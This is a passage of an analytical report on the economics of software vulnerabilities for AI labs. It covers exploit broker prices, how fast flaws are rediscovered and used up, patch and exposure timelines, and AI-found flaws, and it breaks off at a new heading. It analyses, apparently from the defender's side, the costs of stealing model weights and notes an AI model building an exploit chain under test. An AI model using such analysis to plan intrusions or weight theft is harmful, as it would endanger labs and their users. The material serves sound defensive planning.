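The two iPhone sales come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, which traces them to Forbes and The Washington Post. AI agents assembled the compilation, and at least one entry is doubtful. It lists a $95,000 Windows exploit as a Hacking Team purchase, but Tsyrklevich found signs that the deal fell through. The emails about it stopped before testing began, and the broker kept listing the exploit as available.

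The sales are too few and too varied to show a trend. In the last one, an executive at a US defence contractor stole eight exploits from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker for an average of about $160,000 each. A thief can accept far less than the exploits cost to develop, so the price is weak evidence of how hard they were to build. It does show what the broker had to pay for tools made for Western intelligence agencies.

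### Advertised offers

Offers are far more plentiful. The figures below, also from the compilation, are the most that two brokers said they would pay.

| Target | Zerodium, 2015 | Zerodium, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2019 | Crowdfense, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, full chain | $500,000 | $2 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Android, full chain | $100,000 | $2.5 million | $3 million | $5 million |
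| Chrome | $80,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million |

According to the compilation, *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (Dellago, Simpson and Woods, 2022) found that these advertised price ceilings grew about 44% a year and that deals usually close at 30% to 70% of the ceiling. At that growth rate, the ceilings double every 1.9 years.

Some of the growth in the table comes from comparing different brokers' prices. Zerodium, which published the first open price list, appears to have closed in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek, and Crowdfense had more money to spend. Between 2019 and 2024, Crowdfense's own ceilings for iPhone, Android and Chrome rose by only 11% to 18% a year, though its ceiling for Apple's Safari browser rose by 48%. Pesoli and colleagues cite press reports in which people in the industry attribute the increases to the extra time and complexity of breaking hardened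 products. This fits Schechter's idea that prices rise with difficulty.

Operation Zero's offers are harder to reconcile with it. The broker advertised up to $200,000 until early 2023, then $20 million for a full chain of phone exploits that September. By August 2025 its founder had lowered the figure to $2.5 million, though phones had not become eight times easier to break. The compilation concludes that advertised prices exceed real ones more than a hundredfold, but it compares the $20 million offer, a maximum for one of the hardest attacks, with the $160,000 average for eight stolen exploits.

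Brokers seldom reveal whether anyone has accepted an offer, so an offer on its own gives neither of Schechter's limits on the cost to break. That cost is below the offered price if someone has accepted, and probably above it if nobody has.

### Why price and difficulty come apart

Even real sale prices can be a poor guide to how hard an exploit was to build, because there are so few buyers. When Miller offered his Linux exploit to US agencies in 2006, one offered $10,000. Another quickly agreed to pay his asking price of $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, but eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Miller thought he might have misjudged its value by a factor of ten or more.

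Buyers also have different standards. DeSombre Bernsen (2025) argues in *Crash exploit and burn* that US agencies insist on very high accuracy, trust and stealth, which steers their money towards the most expensive exploits. China uses shorter, decentralised contracts and keeps using exploits after the flaws become public. An attacker who can accept an exploit that sometimes fails or sets off an alarm will pay less than US agencies do.

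The prices of phone chains are also a poor guide to the cost of getting into a company. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* found that a Chinese buyer listed much lower prices for flaws in edge devices than for laptop and phone exploits. Edge devices are the firewalls and VPN gateways where a company's network meets the internet. One forum seller in 2024 asked about $30,000 for a non-exclusive exploit against Fortinet's VPN software, and twice that for exclusive rights.

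Many attacks need no new exploit. Pesoli and colleagues compare two large sets of incident data from 2025. In Verizon's, 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, 22% with misused credentials and 16% with phishing. In Mandiant's own investigations, the shares were 33%, 16% and 14% of the cases where it could identify the entry point. Even experienced military and intelligence hackers mostly rely on known exploits, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*. If a stolen password costs $5,000 and gives the same access as a $500,000 exploit, the cost to break is $5,000. The exploit's price becomes relevant once the lab has closed the cheaper routes.

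### Cheap flaws and expensive chains

By September 2026, a model could find one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine for about $4 of computing. That year, Crowdfense was still advertising up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain. People disagree about how both can be true and how long they will stay true.

Part of the answer is that a raw bug report is only the start of the work. Pesoli and colleagues express the cost of a finding with proven impact as

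C = (G + V + I) / (N × s × e)

where *G* is the cost of generating *N* candidate reports, *V* the cost of checking them and *I* the cost of establishing what an attacker could do with the genuine ones. The share of reports that are genuine is *s*, and the share of those that an attacker could exploit is *e*. Suppose 1,000 reports cost $5 each to generate and $100 each to check, 100 prove genuine, each of those takes $2,000 of work to assess, and 5 turn out to be exploitable. The total is $305,000, or $61,000 for each exploitable flaw. Free computing for the search would lower that only to $60,000.

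This explains the gap as long as people do the checking and build the exploits. Pesoli and colleagues wrote in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra built a whole browser exploit chain without human direction that September. If the computing cost was around $50,000 to $80,000, that is 2% or 3% of the $3 million Crowdfense advertises for Chrome. Some of the rest pays for things OpenAI's experiment didn't need, such as avoiding detection and keeping the exploit working after updates. Some may be the difference between the advertised price and what the broker actually pays. Misuse filters also keep most outsiders from using Astra this way, so it adds little to the supply of exploits offered to brokers.

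In 2026, a single zero-day could still cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Chris Canal in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. His company, EquiStamp, tests AI models, and he wanted zero-days for a benchmark. One AI company told him that its model could find new ones by itself.

d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, argues that AI changes what a zero-day is worth before anyone has even found it. She works at Margin Research, a small security firm in New York, and defines a half-day as a zero-day in software that frontier models search heavily, so a buyer has to assume that it won't last. She expects the most popular products to suffer most, because many of the best exploit developers now work for AI labs and train models on the targets they know. Buyers also have to worry that a rival holds the same exploit, or that the seller's AI tools belong to someone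 who could expose it. Half-days keep some value in her account, but the market for them could swing quickly between glut and shortage.

She gives no price data for her argument, but simple arithmetic shows how large the effect could be. Suppose access to a target is worth $100,000 a month to an intelligence service, and flaws of a certain kind stay secret for 20 months on average. An exploit is then worth up to $2 million. If other people's models start finding such flaws after 5 months, it is worth at most $500,000, although it is no easier to build. A fall in price could therefore be bad news for a lab, if attackers are building exploits more cheaply, or good news, if defenders are removing flaws sooner.

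An attacker stealing model weights may need access for only a few days or weeks, so a half-day is almost as useful to them as a flaw that would have stayed secret for years. It should also cost less.

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek, whose company AISLE sells AI vulnerability scanning, argues that finding vulnerabilities is not becoming a commodity. He accepts that shallow flaws have lost most of their value, since everyone who queries the same public models gets the same results, but he thinks this makes flaws that only one party can find more valuable. As evidence, he cites the top prices brokers pay for exploits, which rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and to between $7 million and $9 million today, while automated tools kept improving.

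Vlcek and d'Antoine agree about flaws that public models can find, but his price evidence is weak for the harder ones. He describes the figures as prices paid, but they are offers. They show that older automated tools did not bring down the price of the hardest exploits, but they end too early to show the effect of AI. The latest come from Crowdfense's 2024 list, which predates any model that could build exploits of this kind. ForkLog found the broker's maximum offers for iPhone and Android exploits unchanged in 2026. Perhaps AI has not affected the top of the market yet, or perhaps Crowdfense hasn't revised its list. Confirmed sales from late 2026 would be much better evidence.

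### An attack that needs three exploits

Suppose an attacker needs three exploits in sequence to reach a lab's model weights. A browser exploit gets them onto an employee's laptop, a Linux kernel exploit makes them administrator of a research machine, and a third exploit gets them through the gateway in front of the servers that hold the weights. At invented prices of $300,000, $100,000 and $600,000, the exploits cost $1 million in total, the entire budget RAND assumes for a crime syndicate. Suppose the attacker could also get the weights by bribing an insider for $500,000.

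| What AI makes 90% cheaper | Browser | Kernel | Gateway | All three exploits | Cheapest route, including the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| The kernel exploit | $300,000 | $10,000 | $600,000 | $910,000 | $500,000 |
| The gateway exploit | $300,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $460,000 | $460,000 |
| All three | $30,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

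If one exploit makes up a share *s* of the total and becomes *k* times cheaper, the whole set becomes

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times cheaper. The kernel exploit is a tenth of the total, so even if it were free the set would be only 1.1 times cheaper. For the gateway exploit the limit is 2.5 times. When all three fall together, the total falls by the full factor of ten, and a syndicate with $1 million can buy ten sets instead of one.

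The attack never really cost $1 million, because bribing the insider was cheaper, so a cheaper kernel exploit doesn't lower the cost of the attack. Exploits become the cheapest route only when the gateway's price falls, and after that every drop in exploit prices makes the theft cheaper. A lab could therefore see exploit prices fall for some time without becoming cheaper to rob, and then lose most of its protection quickly. The last row is probably the best guide to where prices are heading, even though the 90% is invented, because models have been getting better at browser and kernel exploits at the same time.

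An exploit's reliability can matter more than its price. Suppose the browser and gateway exploits each work 90% of the time and the kernel exploit works 50% of the time, and that a failed attempt exposes all three, so the attacker has to buy a new set. The chain then works 40.5% of the time, and at the original prices a successful theft costs $2.5 million on average. Getting the same kernel exploit for free would reduce this to $2.2 million, while paying the original price for one that worked 90% of the time would reduce it to $1.4 million. Reliability has the larger effect here because the chain's price is the sum of the exploits' prices, but its success rate is the product of their success rates.

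A real lab could look up offers for browser exploits, but it would find no market price for an exploit of a gateway it wrote itself. It could estimate that price with Schechter's method, by offering a rising reward to anyone who gets a dummy file out of a copy of its weight servers. The offer would have to stay open because each new model could lower the cost of an attack. Participants would also need the strongest models with the misuse filters off. Otherwise the lab would learn only what the attack costs someone with weaker tools than a thief might have.

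## Whether finding flaws uses them up

A lab that pays for reports of flaws, or scans its own software with a strong model, becomes safer only when it fixes flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. How often that happens depends on how many flaws remain and how often two searchers find the same one.

Suppose attackers will find 10 flaws in a program over the next year, and the lab finds and fixes 50 before they start. If the program has 100 flaws and both sides search at random, the lab removes about half of what the attackers would have found. If the program has 10,000 flaws, the same 50 fixes remove one in 200, and the attackers still find about 10. Real searches overlap more than random ones, because some flaws are easier to find than others and people with similar tools look in similar places, so the lab's 50 fixes could include most of the attackers' 10 even in a program with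 thousands of flaws left.

### Whether reports slow down as software ages

Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* raised the best-known doubts about searching for flaws. He reasoned that if finding flaws used them up, any one version of a program should yield fewer reports as it aged. He looked for this decline in 1,391 flaws from a US government index. Windows NT 4.0, with 111 flaws, and Solaris 2.5.1, with 106, showed no decline over their lives. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 were clearly reported less often as they aged. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates depletion, gave an estimate of about 2.8 years to find half the flaws.

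Rescorla also set out when reporting a flaw reduces harm. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would have found it anyway, *A* the damage they do while only they know about it, and *B* the damage after everyone knows, which can be large because owners are slow to install patches. Reporting the flaw causes *B* for certain. Keeping quiet causes *A* + *B*, but only with probability *p*. Reporting is therefore better only if

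p × (A + B) > B

If secret attacks do a fifth as much damage as public ones, *p* has to exceed 83%. Rescorla thought it was usually far lower.

This argument is much weaker for software a lab writes for itself, because the lab can install the fix before anyone else learns of the flaw. Rescorla accepted that such quiet fixes change the calculation. Such fixes are rarely possible for Linux and other open-source software, because the published fix reveals the flaw.

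His low estimate of *p* also assumes that every hidden flaw is equally likely to be found next. In a 2004 mailing-list thread about the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter found the decline that Rescorla had missed. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first, and traced 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years back to the version that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a model fitted to the data, they estimated that people had found about two thirds of the older flaws, which would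 leave about 42 undiscovered. But finding the first half of the 87 took 2.6 years, and the true median lifetime is longer because that figure leaves out the flaws nobody had found yet.

The two studies disagree partly because Rescorla dated flaws by the earliest version listed as affected, while Ozment and Schechter read the old source code. OpenBSD may also be unusual, since few programs get such careful attention. Neither study could measure how hard people were searching for flaws, so a fall in reports might mean only that people had lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, give some reason to worry about this, because they found that the number of people committing security fixes in the Mozilla and Tomcat projects rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes.

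The OpenBSD result has held up over a longer period. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with age, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. So before AI, persistent searching probably did use up old flaws in well-maintained software, but it took years.

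### How long a secret flaw survives

Public reports rarely cover the flaws that attackers keep to themselves. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had rare access to 207 exploits that a private group they call BUSBY had gathered since 2002. An exploit survived for 6.9 years on average before the flaw it used became public. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Building an exploit took a median of 22 days once BUSBY had the flaw, so a few weeks' work typically produced an exploit that lasted for years.

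In a typical one-year period, outsiders found and disclosed 5.8% of the collection. The figure was under 1% for 90 days and 40% for the full 14 years. The yearly figure looks too low because an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13% of the collection each year if the risk were constant. The 5.8% is a median of periods that varied a great deal, so it probably understates a stockpile's average yearly loss.

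Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that their exploits usually stopped working because a vendor happened to rewrite the code, and less often because someone else found the same flaw. But BUSBY's records show that searching by others was the larger threat to this stockpile, even before AI. Outsiders had found and published 75 of the 207 flaws, while rewrites had removed 21 from current versions.

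At least one seller thought RAND's average of 6.9 years was far too long. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit company Exodus, who put the average nearer one year and the maximum at three. He was drawing on experience in a market that had grown quickly in the previous five years, whereas RAND's data went back to 2002.

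*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured rediscovery by counting how often two parties reported the same flaw to a developer. It used 2,679 records, nearly all of high or critical severity.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
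| OpenSSL, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the corrected figures. Some of the Chrome duplicates in the paper's first version were repeat reports from a single source, such as Google's own testing system. Removing these and similar errors lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

### Why the estimates of rediscovery differ

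Herr and colleagues' 12.7% rediscovery rate and RAND's 5.8% cover different lengths of time. Herr and colleagues' data include a second report only if it arrives before the fix becomes public, because afterwards nobody has a reason to send one. That window may be only a week for some open-source projects. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the observed rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The 12.7% rate would probably have been higher if every developer had waited a year before fixing anything.

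The two studies also sampled different flaws. BUSBY kept flaws that were good enough to build exploits from, while bug hunters report whatever they find, often with the same tools. Ablon and Bogart noted that fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs until it crashes) often finds different flaws than reading code does. More people find the easy flaws. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that its customers received duplicate reports for 17% of the most severe flaws but 28% of those one grade lower.

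These rates also depend on how well discoveries are recorded. Two teams found Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one. The library's 3.5% is therefore very weak evidence of how often separate teams find the same flaw.

Neither study measured what a lab would most like to know, how often an attacker secretly finds a flaw that another attacker or a defender also has. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND measured how often secret flaws became public, not how often hostile intelligence agencies found them in secret. Herr and colleagues counted only people who chose to report what they found.

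In RAND's security levels, an attacker with 50 zero-days is much more dangerous than one with 2. At 5.8% a year, other people's discoveries would leave the first attacker with 47 after a year. If Brown's one-year average is right and the risk of rediscovery is constant, about 18 would be left. Both numbers are far more than 2, so before AI a lab could not count on rediscovery to disarm such an attacker within a year.

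### Why searching gets harder

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued that under ideal conditions, making bugs easier to find helps attack and defence equally. The reasoning starts from a regularity in large programs whose flaws vary widely in difficulty. Testers find the easy ones first, so the rate of discovery falls roughly in proportion to the testing already done:

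flaws found per hour = K / t

where *t* is the number of hours of testing so far and *K* is a constant for the program. Suppose *K* is 10 and defenders have tested for 1,000 hours and fixed what they found. An attacker with the same tools then needs about 100 hours to find a new flaw.

If both sides had a tool that was ten times better, and the defenders had used it throughout, their 1,000 hours would equal 10,000 hours with the old tool. An attacker with the old tool would then need 1,000 hours per flaw, but an attacker with the new one would need 100, the same as before.

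However, the defenders did their 1,000 hours with the old tool, so when the better one arrives, the attacker needs only 10 hours per flaw. To raise that back to 100, the defenders must spend about 900 hours repeating most of their work with the new tool. A better model therefore leaves defenders temporarily worse off even when both sides have equal access to it, and how much worse off depends on how soon they search everything again.

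Even at best, the balance stays where it was, in favour of attackers. The defenders in this example work for 1,000 hours so that an attacker needs 100 hours to find one flaw. Rescorla describes Anderson's earlier explanation: when a program has many flaws that are each hard to find, a defender has to find all of them to stop an attacker who needs just one.

The same formula helps explain Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk's finding that, in fuzzing, discovering linearly more new flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If the rate of discovery falls as *K* / *t*, the total found grows with the logarithm of *t*, so each doubling of effort yields the same number of new flaws. With *K* at 10, going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 finds about 7 more, and the next 7 take another 2,000 hours. Finding 70 more than in the first 1,000 hours takes about a thousand times the effort.

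This is discouraging for defenders, but it also limits attackers. Suppose a lab's spending on search stays fixed while the cost of searching halves every three months, the fastest rate the 2026 figures support. The lab's cumulative search effort would eventually double about every three months too, and it would find new flaws in this program at a steady rate of about 28 a year.

That holds only if the better searcher is equivalent to many copies of the old one. A fuzzer finds a flaw by trying inputs until one triggers it, and some flaws need such an unlikely combination of steps that no realistic number of machines would find them. A model that can read the code and reason about it may find the same flaw within minutes. Xint's repeated search for one Chrome flaw seems to show this kind of change, since a later model found within minutes what the best earlier one had missed. Several copies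 of the earlier model probably wouldn't have matched that.

Böhme and Falk's law therefore probably describes each searcher separately. A new, qualitatively better model makes many hard flaws easy to find at once. It finds many of them quickly, and then its returns diminish too.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove a result that shows what this means for repeated scans. Their subject is attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the mathematics applies to any finite list of weaknesses. If there are *N* of them, each round of testing has at least a chance *ε* of finding any given one, and every fix works and lasts, then the chance that any are left after *t* rounds is at most

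N × (1 − ε)^t

If software has 1,000 flaws and each has a 1% chance of being found per round, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having found them all. At 10% per round, about 99 are enough. But if a tool can't recognise some kind of flaw, more rounds won't help. Its scans will find nothing while those flaws remain, and the next model could find them.

### How new code refills the pool

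So far the number of flaws has been fixed when the search begins. In software that people are still writing, it isn't. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats hidden flaws as a pool that fills and drains:

change in hidden flaws = introduced − found − removed by redesign

The last term covers flaws that disappear without anyone finding them, as when a team rewrites or switches off a component. The number of flaws found in a month is the number still hidden multiplied by each flaw's chance of being found that month.

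Suppose a lab's software has 1,000 hidden flaws, new code adds 10 a month, and redesign removes none. If each flaw has a 1% chance of discovery per month, the lab finds 10 a month and the total stays at 1,000. Then a new model makes the search ten times faster. The last column shows what happens if programmers also start writing twice as much code of the same quality.

| Time since search became faster | Hidden flaws | Found per month | Found per month if new flaws double |
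|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| At once | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 months | 594 | 59 | 64 |
| 1 year | 371 | 37 | 44 |
| 2 years | 182 | 18 | 27 |
| 3 years | 125 | 12 | 22 |
| Eventually | 100 | 10 | 20 |

The surge comes from old flaws, and it fades as the lab uses them up. After that, the lab finds flaws only as fast as programmers introduce them. In the long run, better searching reduces the number of flaws still hidden, here by nine tenths but never to zero, without changing the number found each month. Majumdar and Chavan similarly conclude that when an attack surface keeps growing, defenders can eventually deal with every particular weakness yet always have others left.

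To lower the floor, a lab has to write less code, write it more carefully or retire old components. If redesign removed 5 hidden flaws a month in this example, the lab would end up finding 5 a month, and 50 would remain hidden.

Ozment and Schechter traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, whose developers are known for their care, and found that 53 came from the roughly 11 million lines of code added or changed during the study. That is about 5 reported flaws per million lines, and the count was still rising when the study ended.

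The table simplifies by treating all flaws as equally easy to find. In practice, the easy ones would go first, so the surge would be shorter and the hard ones would turn up over a longer period. The table also includes only one improvement in search. If a much better model appears every few months, each one starts a new surge before the last has faded, and the people who fix flaws remain under strain. In Faghani's simulations, which use assumed values, unfixed flaws pile up once discoveries exceed what those people can handle.

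Faster searching also changes how many secret flaws an attacker can stockpile. Suppose the attacker searches a tenth as fast as the lab, and the lab fixes whatever it finds immediately. Before the new model arrives, the attacker holds about 90 flaws. If both sides then become ten times faster at the same time, the stockpile shrinks to about 60 after a year and eventually to 9. The attacker still finds roughly one new flaw a month, because it searches ten times faster but has a tenth as many flaws left to find. But the lab now finds each flaw after 10 months on average instead of 100, so fewer accumulate. If the attacker gets the model six months before the lab, the stockpile first grows to nearly 140.

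Under these assumptions, using up flaws helps the defender by shrinking the attacker's stockpile, but it does little against a thief who needs only one flaw to work for a week.

### What AI scans have shown so far

Events in 2026 look like the start of such a surge. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of critical disclosures that included flaws in GitLab, a widely used system for storing and managing code. Lambert expects the rise to take a long time to level off, though he adds that he isn't a security expert. A growing count doesn't show whether undiscovered flaws are running out, because a surge that will use up most of them looks the same early on as one that will use up very few. Some of the increase also comes from more people searching.

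Chrome's JavaScript engine offers better evidence, because so many people have searched it. Herr and colleagues found 1,798 serious flaws on record for Chrome by 2017, and it has since become a standard target for AI models. Yet GPT-6 Astra still found two unreported flaws there while OpenAI was testing it on known ones, so earlier searches had left flaws that a better searcher could find. The test doesn't show whether Astra found only two because few were left or because it was supposed to be working on something else.

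Some evidence also suggests that AI tools find many of the same flaws as other searchers. In 2026, OpenAI's scanning tool Codex Security independently flagged code patterns that matched four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small program that handles network addresses. This two-thirds overlap is several times what Herr and colleagues measured. Six flaws in one program are far too few to generalise from, and flagging a suspicious pattern is not the same as confirming a flaw. Still, the result fits Vlcek's and d'Antoine's view that flaws within reach of widely used models won't stay secret for long. If overlap is this high, a lab that scans its software with the public models will remove many of the flaws that an attacker with those models would find, even if thousands of harder ones remain.

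A lab can measure the overlap on its own code. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for flaws. If one model finds 60, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two models have found 80 different flaws, so about 20 are left. If only 3 flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 1,000, with almost 900 left to find.

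The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but searches by two language models trained on similar data probably aren't. The models will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low. A lab would get a more accurate estimate by comparing a model with something very different, such as a fuzzer or a human expert, and by repeating the comparison whenever a stronger model arrives. If the new model finds many flaws in code where the old one had stopped finding any, the old model's failure to find more was poor evidence that few remained.

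## How long it takes to fix a flaw and to exploit one

Finding a flaw doesn't protect a lab until the fix is running on its machines, which can take months. An attacker may need only days to exploit the same flaw. The benefit of searching for flaws therefore depends on how fast the lab fixes them and how fast attackers exploit them, and AI is not changing these speeds equally.

### Six steps to a running fix

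Patch latency is the sum of six steps, from confirming the flaw to installing the fix.

| Step | What happens | How much AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Someone reproduces the flaw and checks that it is real | A lot, but people still check many of the reports |
| Rank | Developers decide how urgent it is | Some, when a model can build an exploit as proof |
| Write the fix | A developer changes the code | A lot, but someone has to review the change |
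| Test | Developers check that the fix works and breaks nothing else | Some |
| Release | The supplier packages and publishes the fix | Little |
| Install | The owner updates and often restarts each machine | Little |

Servers that relied on Ubuntu's 19 May update waited 57 days for a fix to Copy Fail, the Linux flaw from spring 2026. The kernel's maintainers wrote the patch in the first 9 days. If a model had written it instantly, the servers would still have waited 48 days.

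Models can already help with the early steps. In CyberScoop's *Inside the race to adapt to an AI-powered security world*, Farzan Karimi, a security executive at the drug company Moderna, described having hundreds of serious findings and no reliable way to tell which ones an attacker could use. A working exploit shows that an attacker could use a given flaw, so his developers know what to fix first. A model's severity rating is less useful. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Fixes written by models also need checking because they can introduce new flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), which cites the security companies 1Password and Veracode.

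AI has changed the installation of patches less than any other step. CyberScoop describes firewalls and network switches that run for decades without an update or a restart. Even well-run companies install most fixes during scheduled maintenance periods, so a patch that is written faster usually still isn't installed until the next one.

### The exposure window

The length of the exposure window follows from patch latency and time to exploit:

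exposure window = max(0, patch latency − time to exploit)

The formula works only if both times are measured from the same moment. Time to exploit is usually measured from disclosure or the patch, so the days between discovery and that point have to be added to it. The formula also gives a slight underestimate, because time to exploit ends at the first attack, which comes after the exploit is written.

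Copy Fail was disclosed on day 37, counting from Theori's report. The first reported attacks came on about day 38 and the fix on day 57, so the exposure window between them was about 19 days. A faster patch would not necessarily have shortened it. If the maintainers had finished the patch 9 days sooner and every later step had moved up equally, attackers would have had the exploit 9 days sooner too, and the window would have been the same length.

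The window could easily have been longer. An attacker who had built an exploit from the public patch by day 10 would have had 47 days to use it, even with the lab patching just as fast.

This is why defenders worry about progress in reading patches. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that Google and its security company Mandiant found an attack framework that exploits patched flaws without human input. An attacker may not need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of it, well before a public patch existed. Open-source projects often rely on embargoes, periods in which only a few developers know the details of a flaw while they prepare a fix. If a rumour is enough to find the flaw, an embargo protects much less.

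### How soon attacks begin

Published times to exploit look more alike than they are, because the clocks start at different points.

| What was timed | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's average for 2025 | Patch becomes available | First exploitation | About −7 days |
| Copy Fail | Patch in the main kernel | First reported attacks | 29 days |
| Copy Fail | Public disclosure | First reported attacks | About 1 day |
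| BeyondTrust flaw, February 2026 | Public disclosure | First attack Google saw | Within 4 days |
| Rejetto flaw, 2026 | Public disclosure | First attacks | Within 1 day |

The first row comes from Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, an annual report on the intrusions that Mandiant investigates. The average time to exploit a flaw was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Most of the fall therefore came before any AI model could build serious exploits. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, so the typical flaw does not necessarily come under attack a week before its patch.

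Patches remain useful even when the average is negative. The negative values must come from zero-days, because attackers can't learn about a flaw from a patch that doesn't exist yet. A few very early attacks can pull the average below zero even if many others come after the patch. Attackers can also exploit the same flaw both before and after it is patched. Help Net Security describes a SharePoint flaw that at least two groups exploited as a zero-day in 2025, and three more exploited after Microsoft released its patches. Prompt patching would have stopped the later groups.

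The average time to exploit is a poor input to the exposure formula for the same reason. Suppose a lab installs every fix 30 days after its release. Attackers exploit one flaw 80 days before the patch and another 66 days after it, so the average time to exploit is −7 days. The formula gives a window of 37 days, but the lab is exposed to the first flaw for 110 days and to the second for none, an average of 55. Installing fixes as soon as they are released would cut the first window to 80 days, the shortest that faster installation could make it.

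The Rejetto flaw, by contrast, became dangerous when it was disclosed. Rejetto HTTP File Server lets people share files from their own computers, and the flaw let an attacker forge a login session. The Hacker News lists it as one of only two flaws credited to Anthropic's searches that attackers are known to have exploited. Attacks began within a day of disclosure, so an owner who waited for weekly maintenance could have been exposed for most of that week.

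### Google's count of disclosed and exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026, provides the best evidence on whether exploitation is becoming more common. Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They exploited only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*).

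Google attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Converting Google's totals to monthly rates provides a check on this explanation.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Rated high-risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Not rated high-risk | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
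| Others | 2.6 | 6.6 |

The evidence strongly supports the first half of Google's explanation. Exploitation of high-risk flaws quadrupled while exploitation of other flaws did not change, so high-risk flaws account for the whole increase. A flaw is rated high-risk if an attacker can exploit it reliably, with serious direct effects and no major obstacle.

If Google's monthly averages for zero-days refer to the same set of flaws, the rate for other exploited flaws rose about two and a half times, which accounts for roughly four of the seven extra flaws per month. Zero-days account for the other three and still make up about 60% of all exploited flaws. Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, even if the supplier already knew about it. Faster patching therefore addresses the fastest-growing part of the problem, but not zero-days, which are the larger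 part.

Google's data includes only exploits that somebody noticed. A careful intelligence service may use a flaw for years without being detected, and a lab has more reason than most companies to expect such an attacker. Disclosures doubled, but Greig notes that many came from a handful of suppliers, including Oracle and Totolink, which makes software for routers. A lab that uses neither company's products would not have seen its own patching work double.

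Google also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. A smaller share of the AI-found flaws were trivial. Google rated 39% of them low-risk and 58% medium-risk, compared with 69% and 28% of the others. About 3% of each group rated above medium, so AI searches found no larger a share of the kind that attackers favour most. Google thinks much of the difference comes from where researchers point their AI agents. Public records also rarely show whether AI found a flaw.

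An AI research agent called Hacktron, used by defenders, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software that companies use for remote access. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Owners who had not patched by the end of that week were at risk, even though a defender's AI had found the flaw.

### Where Project Glasswing's findings wait

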